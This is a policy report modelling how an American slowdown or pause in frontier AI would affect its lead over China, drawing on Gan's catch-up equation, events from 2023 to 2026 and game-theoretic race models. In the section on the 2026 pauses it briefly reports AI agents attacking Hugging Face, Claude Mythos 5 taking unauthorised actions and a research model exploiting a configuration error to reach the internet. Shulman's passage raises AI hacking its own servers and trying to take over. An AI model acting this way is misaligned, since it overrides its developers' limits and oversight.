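A leader that slows down keeps adding to what the follower can copy. If it moves at a steady ν points a month, the gap changes by ν − a − δG, and it settles where those terms balance:

G* = (ν − a) / δ.

If ν is at least a, this level is zero or higher and the follower never overtakes. If ν is smaller than a, the follower eventually overtakes unless the leader first finishes what both are racing to build. To stay in front, the leader only has to match the follower's own research, which is much slower than the follower's full speed.

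In the example with a 20-point gap and a twelve-month catch-up time, about a fifth of the follower's speed comes from its own research. A leader that keeps more than a fifth of its former pace therefore stays ahead indefinitely.

| Leader's speed | Gap after 12 months | Later result |
|---|---|---|
| Full | 20 points | Gap stays at 20 points, catch-up time at 12 months |
| Half | 10 points | Gap settles at 7.5 points, catch-up time at 6.8 months |
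| A quarter | 5 points | Gap settles at 1.2 points, catch-up time at 1.6 months |
| A tenth | 2 points | Follower overtakes after 16 months |
| Halt | 0 | Follower overtakes after 12 months |

In the example without diffusion at the start of this report, a leader at half speed lost its whole lead in two years. In this example, the leader never loses its whole lead by slowing to half speed, but after a while it could no longer halt for a year without losing it.

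Qian, in *Why the US May Never Feel Comfortable Pacing*, quotes Amodei's warning that if democracies slow down by more than the length of their lead, Chinese projects that have not slowed will pull ahead. That would be true if the follower's speed did not depend on the leader's, but in Gan's equation it does. After two years at half speed, the leader is twelve months behind its original schedule, twice its six-month lead, and still eight points in front. Qian also reports that people in Washington wanted the United States to get further ahead before pacing, but nobody she asked could say how far would be enough. For a leader acting alone, the catch-up time that remains at the slower speed is a more useful target than the size of the lead, because it shows how long the leader could stop altogether.

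In the fuller model, the leader normally spends half its compute on capability research. Gan finds that it could cut this share to 0.86 percent and stay ahead, but at 0.5 percent the follower overtakes it after about 20 months. The threshold is so low because Gan's follower is so weak. When both sides have reached the same level, there is nothing left to copy, and the one with more research compute moves faster. To stay ahead of a follower with a sixteenth of its compute, the leader would have to keep a sixteenth of its usual research effort, or about 3 percent of all its compute.

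The AI Futures Project has proposed requiring American companies to use at least 70 percent of their compute to run existing models for customers and at least 25 percent for safety research that they publish, leaving up to 5 percent for making models more capable. This split clears both thresholds, the second by a modest margin. In Gan's run with 5 percent for capability research and 25 percent for safety, the leader stays ahead throughout, but when its lead is smallest, the follower could catch up within 4.5 months of a halt.

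Another of the group's proposals would let companies use only models at least nine months old to automate AI research. Gan's version of that rule cuts the catch-up time to as little as 3.9 months, and a monthly ceiling on risk cuts it to 1.5 months. Both restrain the leader most when its systems are already very capable, which is when the follower can catch up. The AI Futures Project considers that late period the most valuable time to slow down, because the dangers are greater and better models can help with safety research. A leader acting alone would therefore have the least room to slow down during the period when doing so would be most useful.

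### Weakening the follower

The United States could also slow the follower. In Gan's example, cutting either the follower's own research or diffusion by 10 percent adds about 0.6 months to the catch-up time. The two effects differ for larger cuts. Cutting the follower's own research by a quarter raises the catch-up time from 12 months to 13.5, while halving diffusion raises it to 14.9.

Since the autumn, Washington and the American companies have been trying both to curb distillation and to limit Chinese companies' access to remote compute. The rule on overseas data centres took effect on 19 November, and some operators that already serve Chinese companies need permission by 17 February 2027 to continue. A source told Reuters, according to VOA, that delays at Zhipu may push its GLM-5.5 into the first quarter of 2027 or later. A person familiar with Moonshot's operations said that its major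 releases, now about six months apart, could come more than a year apart if it lost all its overseas compute. Chan told VOA that the measures against distillation would have an effect sooner, because they affect the refinement of existing models, while limits on remote compute would mainly affect the large training runs behind the next generation. In Gan's terms, diffusion to Chinese companies would fall first, and their own research would fall later.

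Hindustan Times' *America’s new chip controls will hit China’s AI industry hard* cites IFP figures putting rented overseas compute at nearly a quarter of China's supply and smuggled chips at another fifth. Losing both would remove up to 45 percent of China's compute. On Gan's square-root assumption, that would slow China's own research by about a quarter, which adds only a month and a half to the catch-up time. The benefit is small because this calculation holds the gap at the start of the halt fixed. If the controls worked for a year before a pause, they would also widen that gap.

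### Limits on research and delays before release

ChinaTalk's analysis of an American slowdown, published in December 2026, draws on proposals for pacing from the AI Futures Project, Anton Leicht of the Carnegie Endowment and Avi Parrack of the research organisation Forethought. It covers two scenarios. In one, the government limits the compute companies may use to build models, or their use of AI to automate research. In the other, companies keep building at full speed but wait longer to release each new model so that they can test it for safety.

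ChinaTalk concludes that restrictions on compute or automated research would take away a sizable part of the United States' lead but probably not all of it, because capability rises only slowly with compute. IFP's figures imply that each doubling of compute adds 3.25 months to the lead, so halving American research compute would reduce the lead due to compute from 13 months to just under 10.

The lead that remains after distillation depends on how much distillation is assumed to recover. If it always recovers half of the lead due to compute, China would be about five months behind after such a cut. If it is always worth 6.5 months, China would be only about three months behind, and giving up three-quarters of American compute would erase the lead. In Gan's model, the leader can give up much more than that and stay ahead, because diffusion shrinks as the gap closes. Gan's assumption is more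 reasonable close to parity, since a follower can hardly gain six months from copying a leader that is one month ahead. It may be less accurate for a follower some months behind, because the amount it can copy may depend more on its access to models than on the exact size of the gap.

Delaying releases affects the lead differently from pausing development, because the leader does not slow down. ChinaTalk supposes that learning from American work saves China about six months. If American companies waited an extra six months to release their models, Chinese companies would lose about six months of new models to learn from. The gap between the two countries' best released models might hardly change, and the true gap, which includes unreleased models, might even widen.

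An adapted version of Gan's equation shows how. Suppose that American companies had been releasing models as soon as they finished them, that China learns only from released models, and that the companies now add a six-month delay. The gap starts at 20 points, as before. For the first six months no new American model appears, so the delay looks like a halt from outside, and the gap between released models shrinks to 6 points. Inside the companies, however, capability rises by 20 points while China gains 14, so the true gap grows to 26. Once releases resume at their old rate, the gap between released models gradually returns to 20 points and the true gap approaches 40. China's true lag eventually doubles from six months to twelve, although its lag measured by release dates returns to six.

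That is the most a delay could achieve, because unreleased work can also reach China through theft, hiring and conversations between researchers. Protecting models better during the delay would matter as much as the delay itself. American companies would also lose some revenue, although ChinaTalk doubts that all of it would go to Chinese competitors.

ChinaTalk acknowledges that a delay of this kind is not pacing. Testers get more time with each model before its public release, but companies still have their most capable systems on the original date. The delay would help with risks that begin at release, such as misuse by customers, and much less with those that begin earlier, such as a system escaping during testing. ChinaTalk suggests combining release delays with restrictions on research, so that the delays protect some of the lead that the restrictions use up. On balance, its author thinks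 the United States could regulate without necessarily needing an agreement with China.

### How long the follower stays weak

A follower that slows down can still close the gap. In Gan's equation, a complete halt by the leader always closes it, because the follower's own research continues after diffusion has faded. Losing American help only delays parity by some months. Fast following is therefore a reason to expect the leader to still be ahead after a short pause, but little reason to expect that after a long one.

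The timing of a slowdown also matters. An early slowdown delays China mostly at modest levels of capability, where a delay does less good, and it may leave the leader with a smaller margin when more dangerous systems arrive. The AI Futures Project grants that aggressive early pacing would seem to reduce the lead for later pacing, but argues that American companies are far from secure against theft by states. If they race ahead with weak security, China may obtain superhuman systems soon after they do, whereas pacing while improving security might leave them with a larger lead at that level. This argument depends on security improving faster than Chinese capability, and the group does not estimate either rate for the comparison.

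Another reply, based on Gan's equation, is that a lead can recover after a halt. If the leader in the 20-point example halts for six months, its lead falls to 6 points. If it then returns to its old speed, the gap grows back towards 20 points, the level at which the follower keeps pace, and reaches about 17 after a year. A halt well before the dangerous period might therefore leave the lead only slightly smaller when that period begins. A halt during that period is harder to recover from, because progress from automated coding to superhuman experts takes only 18 months in Gan's model.

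Chip factories would also keep running during a pause on training. Gan assumes that compute grows equally fast on both sides, but a follower could use a long pause to build up its own chip industry and raise its share of compute. China is trying to build such an industry. Its memory maker CXMT has begun producing HBM3, a type of memory that South Korean companies began shipping in 2022, but only a fifth of the output is usable, according to Hindustan Times. Paul Triolo of the consulting firm DGA-Albright Stonebridge Group told VOA that 2027 would be critical in showing whether Chinese hardware can sustain long training runs at close to Western performance. Astral Codex Ten wrote in 2025 that China itself expected to need ten years to catch up in chip production.

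If that is roughly right, domestic chips would make little difference in a one-year halt. They would matter more in a pause like that in *Plan A*, an AI Futures Project scenario in which the United States and China stop frontier development from 2035 to 2040. By then China would have had many years to build chip factories, and neither country would have to stop its factories during the pause.

### Restarting with more compute

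A leader that loses its lead during a pause may regain it. In one of Gan's runs, the leader stops for 36 months just after automating coding, while the follower continues. The follower passes the leader's level after twelve months, but the leader restarts at month 36 and still reaches the final milestone first, at month 39.6.

By Gan's equations, the leader passes the follower again less than two months after restarting, because the leader's data centres kept growing during the pause. In 36 months its compute doubles six times, to 64 times the original amount. Research speed rises with the square root of compute, so research runs eight times as fast as at the start, and progress that would have taken 18 months takes 3.6 months. The follower's compute has grown by the same factor, but once it overtakes the leader it has nobody to copy, and its own research runs at 13 percent of the leader's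 speed at the same date and capability level.

This result depends on the follower being as weak as Gan assumes. If the follower has a sixteenth of the leader's compute, its own research is a quarter as fast as the leader's, and under the same equations it reaches the final milestone at about month 38, before the leader. If the pause lasted 24 months instead of 36, the leader would still finish first, between months 30 and 31. A country that relied on restarting would need to know both its rival's compute and how long the pause would last.

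Other assumptions in the run could favour either side. Gan treats the growth of compute as given and acknowledges that pacing can change the incentive to invest. If companies could not sell better models for three years, they might build fewer data centres, and the leader would restart with less compute than the run assumes. Rules that let them keep selling access to existing models would reduce that effect. Gan also assumes that only the follower learns from its rival. A leader that restarted from behind could also copy its rival, especially if the follower had published its models for anyone to download.

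The leader may also have made some progress during a pause. The AI Futures Project warns that while training is paused, companies could generate data for later runs and keep making their models cheaper to run. The group also expects that unused compute could lead to very rapid progress once an international agreement ended. Its *Plan A* therefore proposes that each side be able to destroy the other's compute. The group considers this less important for a domestic pause, which would be shorter.

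In Gan's run, the leader spends nearly 26 months behind the follower even if it finishes first. Gan notes that a temporary lead can be valuable if its holder can use it before either side reaches the final milestone. A government that planned to catch up after restarting would have to accept its rival having the world's most capable systems for about two years.

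## What happened when the frontier stood still, 2023 to 2026

No government has halted frontier AI development, so nobody can check the calculated catch-up times against a real pause. The nearest substitutes are the year after OpenAI released GPT-4, when the best available model hardly improved, and some weeks in 2026 when OpenAI and Anthropic each stopped part of their training.

### The year after GPT-4

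GPT-4 came out on 14 March 2023 and scores 125.8 on Epoch AI's capability index. The first model to beat it, Anthropic's Claude 3 Opus, came out on 29 February 2024 and scores just under 127. By Epoch AI's count, GPT-4 led for 352 days. No later model has led for more than 98 days, and the median lead is about seven weeks. During the standstill, Chinese developers went from far behind to almost level.

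| Date | Best Chinese model with a score | Score | Points behind the best American model | Months since GPT-4's release |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 6 September 2023 | Baichuan2-13B | 100.2 | 25.6 | 5.8 |
| 28 September 2023 | Qwen-14B | 111.8 | 13.9 | 6.5 |
| 2 November 2023 | Yi-34B | 117.3 | 8.5 | 7.7 |
| 7 May 2024 | DeepSeek-V2 | 125.5 | 1.7 | 13.8 |

DeepSeek-V2 scored 0.2 points below GPT-4, which counts as a match under Epoch AI's one-point tolerance. The score gap had almost closed, but the lag had grown from about six months to 14, because it was measured from GPT-4's release until another model matched it. If the lag is measured instead from the day Claude 3 Opus ended GPT-4's lead, it was only ten weeks.

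Chinese models gained 17 points in the first two months of this period and only eight in the next six. A follower that runs out of things to copy would slow down in this way, as in Gan's equation. But the early scores are for small models and are very uncertain (Baichuan2-13B's margin of error is 29 points wide). Epoch AI also has no score for two larger Chinese models released in between, DeepSeek LLM 67B and Qwen1.5-72B, and one of them may have come close to GPT-4 sooner.

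DeepSeek also needed much less computation than OpenAI. Epoch AI estimates that training GPT-4 took 21 times as many operations as training DeepSeek-V2. Spread over 14 months, that is a reduction by a factor of about 14 a year, just below MIRI's range of 16 to 60. While the leader is paused, the computation needed to match it falls every month, so a shortage of chips holds a follower back less than it would during a race.

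### Why that year was not a pause

The American companies had kept working, but most of them were followers too. Anthropic's Claude 2, released in July 2023, scores 119, and Google's Gemini 1.0 Pro, released that December, scores below 117. Anthropic took eleven and a half months to pass GPT-4, and DeepSeek took almost 14 months to match it. The standstill therefore mostly reflects OpenAI's lead over everyone else, and only to a small extent America's lead over China.

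OpenAI released an improved model, GPT-4 Turbo, in November 2023. Epoch AI gives no score for that version, so the frontier may have advanced more than the index suggests. The margins of error for GPT-4 and Claude 3 Opus are also 10 to 12 points wide, enough to hide a year of progress at the pace of the time.

Followers could meanwhile learn from new American models below the frontier. In July 2023 Meta let anyone download Llama 2, whose largest version scored higher than any Chinese model on the index until November. A ceiling at GPT-4's level would also have allowed this release, but a mutual pause would have prevented it if Meta couldn't train anything better than it already had. Washington, by contrast, tried to hold China back by tightening its export controls on AI chips in October 2023. Chinese companies could still use the chips they had already bought, and the scores don't show how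 much the new rules slowed them.

The releases that followed are the best evidence that private work had continued. Epoch AI finds that growth in the best score sped up by 90 percent in April 2024. OpenAI's GPT-4o appeared six days after DeepSeek-V2 and scored three points higher. In December 2024 OpenAI released o1, a model trained to reason at length before answering. It scored 142.3, which was 13 points higher than Alibaba's Qwen2.5-72B, then the highest-scoring Chinese model. A month later, DeepSeek's R1 cut the gap to three points.

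So the year after GPT-4 resembles a long delay in releases more than a halt. The gap narrowed and then widened again, as in the adapted version of Gan's equation. But o1 also used a new training method, so the scores do not prove the explanation. A state that stopped frontier training would leave its companies without that reserve of unreleased progress.

### What OpenAI and Anthropic stopped in 2026

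The pauses of 2026 stopped only some training. They began after OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, in July. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), published on 18 August, describes several restrictions. OpenAI first stopped its frontier models from running code or using internet tools on its research computers, then allowed such work again case by case. For two weeks it suspended reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts tasks and is rewarded for success, on its latest models intended for release. It held back its largest planned reinforcement learning run for longer. Smaller training runs and evaluations continued, as did sales of existing products.

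Meanwhile, a second concern emerged on 7 August, when OpenAI announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that it could not rule out critical hacking ability in Astra, a model it had not yet released. Much of the work on Astra had to wait for more secure computing environments, and OpenAI moved safety research there first. It voluntarily told the White House that the release would be late, according to Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026).

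The large run restarted on 28 August. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) adds that the company was still holding back some smaller experimental runs on 1 September. Two days later, OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra, which its *Safety overview* (2026) calls the most capable model the company had broadly deployed. The large run was for later versions, so only they would show any loss of capability from the delay.

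Anthropic revealed its own pause at the turn of the month. *Anthropic pauses some AI training following rogue agent hacks* (Nolan, 2026) reports that the company had stopped training unreleased models for several weeks after two incidents, including one in which Claude Mythos 5 took unauthorised actions. The pause covered high-risk training environments, not all of the company's research. Nolan calls Anthropic the second leading laboratory to disclose a pause. No agreement required the other American developers or any Chinese developer to pause.

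OpenAI's September pause was wider. After a research model exploited a configuration error to gain limited access to the internet, the company stopped training and evaluating its most capable models, according to NDTV's *OpenAI Resumes Training AI Models Without Internet After Cyber Incidents*. OpenAI also suspended internal use of those models. NDTV dates the incident to 2 September, but the pause began on 20 September, based on OpenAI's statement that training resumed on 1 October after an 11-day pause, quoted in The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns*.

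The September pause has ended, though OpenAI now bars frontier training runs from accessing the internet. It announced the restart on 23 October, more than three weeks after training resumed, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026). Customers could use its models throughout the pause. On 29 September, OpenAI (2026) even updated its safety documentation to describe a new product, always-on agents called dots that run on Astra.

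Around the same time, OpenAI shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to release in October. The decision kept a finished model from customers and competitors, but OpenAI still has whatever it learned from training it.

| Pause | What stopped | What continued | Largest possible effect on the frontier, in index points |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, two weeks after the July attack | Reinforcement learning on the newest models meant for release | Smaller runs, evaluations, products | 0.5 to 0.6 |
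| OpenAI, late July to 28 August | Its largest planned reinforcement learning run | Smaller runs, preparations to release Astra | About 1.5 |
| Anthropic, several weeks in summer | High-risk training of unreleased models | Other research, released models | About 0.3 for each week |
| OpenAI, 20 September to 1 October | Training, evaluation and internal use of its most capable models | Products, security testing | 0.4 |

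The last column comes from Epoch AI's measured trend, in which the best score has risen by 14 points a year since September 2024. It is calculated as if all frontier progress had stopped during each pause. This overstates the effect, since a rival could release a better model at any time.

### What Chinese rivals did meanwhile

The most prominent Chinese release of the summer came just before the first pause. Moonshot announced Kimi K3 on 16 July and planned to publish its weights on the 27th. According to scaling01, it was by far the largest open-weight model to date, with 2.8 trillion parameters. K3 beat Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 on 12 of the 35 tests for which Moonshot published results, and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol on 19. According to Axios' *China just erased America's AI lead* (2026), it also beat both in Arena's comparison of how well models program the visible part of websites.

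Moonshot had finished K3 before OpenAI's two-week halt began, so comparing American and Chinese models before and after the halt could wrongly credit it with some of this progress. Large models take months to prepare, so a rival's releases during a two-week pause provide almost no evidence of how it reacted.

Later measurements do not show that the pauses helped China either. Epoch's estimate of China's lag in November was still about the average since 2023. The new limits on rented chips and distillation could have offset any gain, although the gain from such short pauses would have been small anyway.

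### Too small to measure

At 14 to 15 points a year, the frontier advances 0.5 to 0.6 points in two weeks. Epoch AI's estimates for existing models change by more than that when it recalculates the whole index, which it does whenever it adds tests and models. Between its tables of late 2025 and mid-2026, the score of OpenAI's GPT-5.2 rose from 152.0 to 153.8 and that of DeepSeek-V3.2 from 144.6 to 146.6, while Google's Gemini 3 Flash fell from 152.9 to 150.7, although the models themselves had not changed.

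Some of these revisions cancel out in comparisons between countries. The gap between GPT-5.2 and DeepSeek-V3.2 changed by only 0.3 points because both scores went up. But the gap between Gemini 3 Flash and DeepSeek-V3.2 shrank from 8.3 points to 4.1, the equivalent of almost four months of frontier progress.

Each score also has a margin of error. For GPT-5.5 Pro, the best model in the mid-2026 table, the range is 158.4 to 170.3, which equals about ten months of progress. The timing of releases adds more noise. A new model takes the lead about every seven weeks, so the top score usually rises by about two points at a time, three or four times the effect of a two-week halt.

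A complete halt of the frontier would have to last more than seven weeks for its effect to exceed the two-point revisions, and five months for it to exceed half the width of GPT-5.5 Pro's margin of error. A halt at a single company would have to last longer, and might never be visible if others kept advancing.

OpenAI's new safeguards may slow it more than the two-week halt did. The company estimates that its new monitoring adds roughly 20 percent to the cost of the computation it covers. If that applied to all of OpenAI's computation and its rivals had no such cost, OpenAI would lose about 0.9 months of its lead, according to the formula based on IFP's figures. The real loss must be smaller because the monitoring covers only part of the work, but the loss lasts as long as the monitoring does.

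### What a pause of months would add

OpenAI and Anthropic have shown that a leading company will voluntarily stop valuable work after a serious failure, and that it can do so for a few weeks without an obvious loss of position. They chose what to stop, kept selling their products, and restarted once they were satisfied with their own repairs. This does not show that they would accept a halt whose length a government decides. Anthropic had promised to pause training if its models' capabilities outgrew its ability to control them, but according to Axios, it withdrew that commitment in February 2026, months before it actually paused.

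The Chinese response would differ too. Two weeks is too short for a company to raise money, build a data centre or redirect its research because a rival has stopped. In a pause of six months or more, announced in advance, Chinese developers could do all three, and their government could help them. Neither episode is evidence of what they would choose to do.

The pauses were also too short to show whether Chinese progress depends on American progress, as the longer catch-up times assume. In Gan's example with a twelve-month catch-up time, the follower is only about 6 percent slower two weeks after the leader stops, and more than 50 percent slower after six months.

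Even a six-month halt might not settle the matter. In mid-2026, before Kimi K3, the best American model on the index led the best Chinese one by eight points. In Gan's example, scaled down to that gap, a follower that depends heavily on the leader would still be 2.5 points behind after six months, while one that needed no help would have caught up. Epoch AI's revisions have moved some scores by almost as much. To know during a pause how fast the follower was catching up, governments would need to test both countries' best models directly, including the unreleased ones.

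## Whether a smaller lead makes development more dangerous

Suppose testers find a dangerous flaw in the leader's newest system, and repairing it will take six months. If the nearest rival needs a year to catch up, the leader can stop to repair the flaw and still be ahead. If the rival needs only two months, the leader must choose between repairing the flaw and keeping its lead. On this view, a lead gives its holder time to work on safety. A pause that binds only the leader uses up that time, possibly years before the most dangerous systems arrive.

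The researcher Carl Shulman expects technological change to speed up enormously once AI can automate the work of improving AI. He told 80,000 Hours that this is also when AI might try to take over or might undermine nuclear deterrence. By then, a system could hack the servers it runs on and undo its developers' precautions, so Shulman argues that it could matter enormously whether developers have two years or only two months for certain safety tasks.

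Shulman thinks an early American pause would leave less slack for that period. The American and Chinese governments could each stop their own companies from carelessly building AI that might overthrow the government. But he thinks they would need to be much more convinced of the danger to do so with a foreign rival close behind. He compares a unilateral pause to NATO destroying all its nuclear weapons and then facing extortion from Russia and China. He would support a binding agreement among the great powers, and he welcomes measures that slow development only a little, such as making companies report the training of powerful new models. He also asks campaigners to consider what happens if they win an American pause but never get the agreement, because the race would then be closer than before.

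Holly Elmore, who runs the campaign group PauseAI US, thinks even a unilateral pause would make the world safer than no pause, because other countries would have no new American research to imitate and would take longer to reach the same insights themselves. Shulman partly agrees, but he still expects the gap to shrink and most of the slowing to come early, when it matters less.

Gan's equation supports both of them. In the example with a twelve-month catch-up time, a halt by the leader delays more dangerous systems everywhere by a year but uses up the whole lead. That may be a good exchange if researchers can make real progress on safety during the year, but it is a poor one if today's systems are too weak for them to learn much from, which was Amodei's objection to the pause proposed in 2023.

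China might also respond in ways the equation leaves out. With less reason to hurry, it might pause too. Or it might keep racing until it had a commanding lead, which would give it time to spend on safety. Shulman considers both possible but less likely than a tighter race.

### Timing a pause to the length of the lead

If a lead gives its holder time for safety work, the holder should choose carefully when to use it. In *Pause For Thought*, an Astral Codex Ten review of a debate on pausing, Scott Alexander describes a "Surgical Pause" that starts just before AI becomes dangerous and lasts almost as long as the lead. This timing would give researchers the most advanced safe systems to experiment on. If the West were about to create dangerous AI and China were two years behind, he suggests, the right length would be 1.9999 years. A single leading company could in theory do this without any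 agreement.

Alexander acknowledges that nobody may know when dangerous AI is near or how long the lead is, so supporters of the idea recommend caution about both. In his example, a leader that paused for 1.9999 years of its two-year lead would restart less than an hour ahead. That would be enough only if the last step took less than an hour or if the leader could advance much faster than its rival after restarting. Otherwise, both would go through the most dangerous stage of development at almost the same time.

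A shrinking lead could also make a government end such a pause hastily, even if the rival never got ahead. Nora Belrose, quoted in Astral Codex Ten, argues that progress in countries outside a pause sets a deadline for lifting it. As those countries catch up, political pressure to resume grows, and the government may find it hard to lift the limits gradually.

Amodei reasons similarly when he limits a slowdown by democracies to the length of their lead. He therefore wants the largest possible lead, to provide "the breathing room we need in order to pace effectively" (quoted in Qian).

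His company has applied the same condition to itself. In February 2026, Anthropic withdrew its promise to pause, and Semafor reported that the company would no longer stop without a significant lead over its competitors. A ceiling that binds only the leader brings its rivals closer, which gives a leader with this policy less reason to stop.

### Keeping a lead and spending it

American officials talk much more about keeping the lead than about using it. In clips that Brookings' *The Beijing Brief* (2026) played in June, Bessent said that China was trailing substantially and that "we want to make sure that we keep that lead", and Interior Secretary Doug Burgum said that the country "cannot lose to China in the AI arms race". *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, 2026) reports that Trump said in September that the United States was leading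 China and everyone else and would stay ahead. It also cites a congressional commission that in 2024 recommended a programme modelled on the Manhattan Project to reach artificial general intelligence first, meaning AI that performs most cognitive tasks at least as well as the most competent people.

The Trump administration uses the lead as an argument against regulation. *Mutually Assured Deregulation* (Abiri, 2025) quotes Trump's executive order on AI, which pledges to "sustain and enhance America's global AI dominance". At a summit in Paris in February 2025, Vice President JD Vance warned that excessive regulation could kill the industry just as it was taking off. According to Abiri, Washington also rejects a global pause, arguing that authoritarian competitors would ignore it.

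None of these statements sets aside any part of the lead for safety. A country racing at full speed is no more careful with a two-year lead than with a two-month lead. Shulman's argument therefore depends on whether the leader would slow down when the time came, and a policy of always staying as far ahead as possible includes no point at which it would.

Qian doubts that Washington would ever consider the lead large enough. If anxiety about China drives the demand for a bigger lead, getting one will not end that demand. Tests have consistently shown Chinese models behind American ones, yet many people in the United States keep describing China as catching up or about to win. They point to its electricity, engineers, data or success in using AI, and conclude that the United States must keep its one advantage at the frontier. Qian thinks most of these strengths would do little for China during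 an American slowdown. For example, leading Chinese laboratories pay about an eighth of American salaries, and at the end of 2025 DeepSeek had a twentieth of Anthropic's staff.

Her argument explains why officials might never agree to slow down, but it does not show that a small lead is as safe as a large one. A government could respond to it by deciding in advance what it would do if its rival needed a given time to catch up. For example, it might commit to stopping for three months after a serious failure as long as its rival needed at least six months to catch up. Officials could then tell when the lead was large enough.

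Abiri makes a different objection, that leads in AI do not last. He rejects the idea that states should put off regulation until they have an unassailable lead and "tidy up later". The United States has far more computing power, and in 2024 it attracted $109 billion in private AI investment against China's $9.3 billion, yet Chinese models have nearly matched American ones. The price of running a model fell 280-fold in the two years to October 2024, and most models released in 2023 were open-source. Abiri also cites a study of 30 semiconductor companies in which those affected by export controls spent more on research and filed more patents.

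Some of this evidence is weaker than it looks, because it measures the shrinking gap partly by percentages of Arena ratings, which have an arbitrary zero point. Epoch AI estimates that Chinese models have lagged American ones by an average of seven months since 2023. Chinese companies have matched each American advance fairly soon, but American companies have kept making new ones. This pattern is a bad basis for expecting a permanent lead, but it still leaves the leader several months that it could use for safety. Waiting is unlikely to turn those months into years, so the timing of a slowdown matters more than the size of the lead hoped for later.

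A large lead can also be dangerous. Rendall and colleagues warn that a state may become more willing to fight if it fears that a rival is about to gain a decisive advantage. Some analysts worry that advanced AI could find missile submarines or make missile defences impenetrable, which would leave the weaker side without a nuclear deterrent. The political scientist James Fearon thinks that countermeasures could defeat even superintelligence, AI far more capable than people. Even if he is right, fear of losing their deterrent could make governments quick to attack in a crisis. Rendall and colleagues add that China does not yet seem determined to race to superintelligence. If they are right, the United States has more time than the lag suggests, and sprinting ahead could provoke China into racing.

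### Why a closer rival makes the leader less careful

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) presents one of the earliest formal models of this problem. In the model, several teams compete to build the first very powerful AI. Each team has a capability *c* and chooses a safety level *s* between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). Precautions slow a team down, so its score is *c* − *s*, and the team with the highest score wins. The winner's AI succeeds with probability *s* and causes a disaster with probability 1 − *s*.

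A team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0, and a rival's success at 1 − *e*, where *e* is the enmity between the teams. A team does not care who wins if the enmity is 0, and thinks a rival's success is as bad as a disaster if it is 1.

Now suppose that every team knows every other team's capability and that the leader is ahead of the second team by Δ. If the leader chooses safety *s*, the second team can win only by cutting its own safety to just under *s* − Δ. Its expected value would then be about *s* − Δ. If it lets the leader win, its expected value is *s*(1 − *e*). Overtaking is not worth the extra risk as long as

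*s* − Δ ≤ *s*(1 − *e*), which means *s* ≤ Δ / *e*.

The leader can therefore maintain a safety level of Δ / *e*, up to the maximum of 1. If it were any more careful, the second team would take the risk and overtake the leader.

With a lead of 0.2, the second team could catch up by giving up a fifth of all possible precautions, while with a lead of 0.6 it would have to give up three fifths.

| Lead (Δ) | Enmity (*e*) | Leader's safety | Chance of disaster |
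|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 1 | 0.2 | 80% |
| 0.6 | 1 | 0.6 | 40% |
| 0.2 | 0.5 | 0.4 | 60% |
| 0.6 | 0.5 | 1 | 0% |

At full enmity, the larger lead halves the chance of disaster. Since safety is the lead divided by the enmity, halving the enmity helps as much as doubling the lead. A pause that halved the lead would therefore leave the leader just as careful if it also halved the enmity. Armstrong and colleagues suggest that rivals could reduce enmity by building trust, sharing technology or joining their projects. A negotiated ceiling might do some of this, but a unilateral halt would give the other side little reason to feel friendlier.

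Additional competitors also increase the danger. If the enmity is 1 and each team's capability is drawn uniformly at random between 0 and 1, the average risk of disaster is 67 percent with two teams and 83 percent with five. A ceiling could add competitors, because it lets every follower with enough resources, including the leader's domestic rivals, reach the leader's level.

Knowing more about capabilities can make a race more dangerous. Suppose two teams have an enmity of 1 and capabilities spread between 0 and 2. If neither team knows even its own capability, both choose complete safety and there is no disaster. If each knows only its own, the risk of disaster is 33 percent, and if each knows both, it is 42 percent. A team that knows its rival is close has a reason to take risks that an uninformed team lacks. Governments that tested both countries' best models during a pause would gain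 this kind of knowledge. It could reassure a leader with a long lead, but if the two sides were nearly level, it could make both more reckless once the pause ended.

In *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races* (2024), Nicholas Emery-Xu, Andrew Park and Robert Trager calculate, according to Gan's summary, how much safety states would choose when they have different information about each other's capabilities. They examine how the risk depends on uncertainty and on how decisive winning the race is. If winning is less decisive, states have less reason to cut corners on safety when a rival is close.

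The 2013 model does not include the passage of time, so a team cannot use up part of its lead. It also assumes that all the teams keep racing. It gives a clear reason to expect teams to be less careful in a closer race, but it cannot show whether a leader should pause.

### When states would choose to race

*Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues, 2026) models two states that each choose between racing to superintelligence and pausing. If a state races and wins, it has a 15 percent chance of losing control of its system. Pausing avoids that risk but slows the state down. A state that pauses can still win, so pausing in this model is closer to very careful development than to a permanent halt. The paper is a preprint that has not been peer reviewed, and two of its seven authors work with the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns to ban superintelligence until it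 is safe.

The states' choices depend on the capability gap and on *C*, the cost of losing control, which both would suffer. *C* is measured against the value of winning safely, so a *C* of 3 means a loss three times as large as that prize. Roussel and colleagues find four possible outcomes:

- In "Safe Harmony", the cost of losing control is so high that both states pause.
- In "Preemption", both race, because each fears the other's victory more than a catastrophe.
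- In "Trust", each will pause if it expects the other to pause and race if it expects the other to race.
- In "Subversion", the leader pauses because it is likely to win anyway, and the follower races because it sees a chance to overtake.

They write that preemption is dominant near parity, when the temptation to cut corners is greatest, but their formulas give a more complicated answer. The table shows the formulas' results for a winner-takes-all contest in which the states are fairly sure what superintelligence requires.

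| Capability gap | Follower's chance of winning if both make the same choice | Both race | Both race or both pause | Only the leader pauses | Both pause |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | *C* below 1.6 | 1.6 to 8.9 | Never | Above 8.9 |
| 0.1 | 27% | *C* below 2.8 | 2.8 to 4.3 | Never | Above 4.3 |
| 0.2 | 12% | *C* below 1.4 | Never | 1.4 to 3.6 | Above 3.6 |
| 0.3 | 5% | Never | Never | *C* below 3.9 | Above 3.9 |

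When two states are nearly level, a race can persist even if both think that losing control would be eight times as bad as winning would be good. Each would prefer that both paused, but neither wants to pause alone. With a gap of 0.2 or more, a leader that fears catastrophe that much pauses whatever its rival does, and the follower then prefers to pause too. In this respect a lead makes development safer, as Shulman expects.

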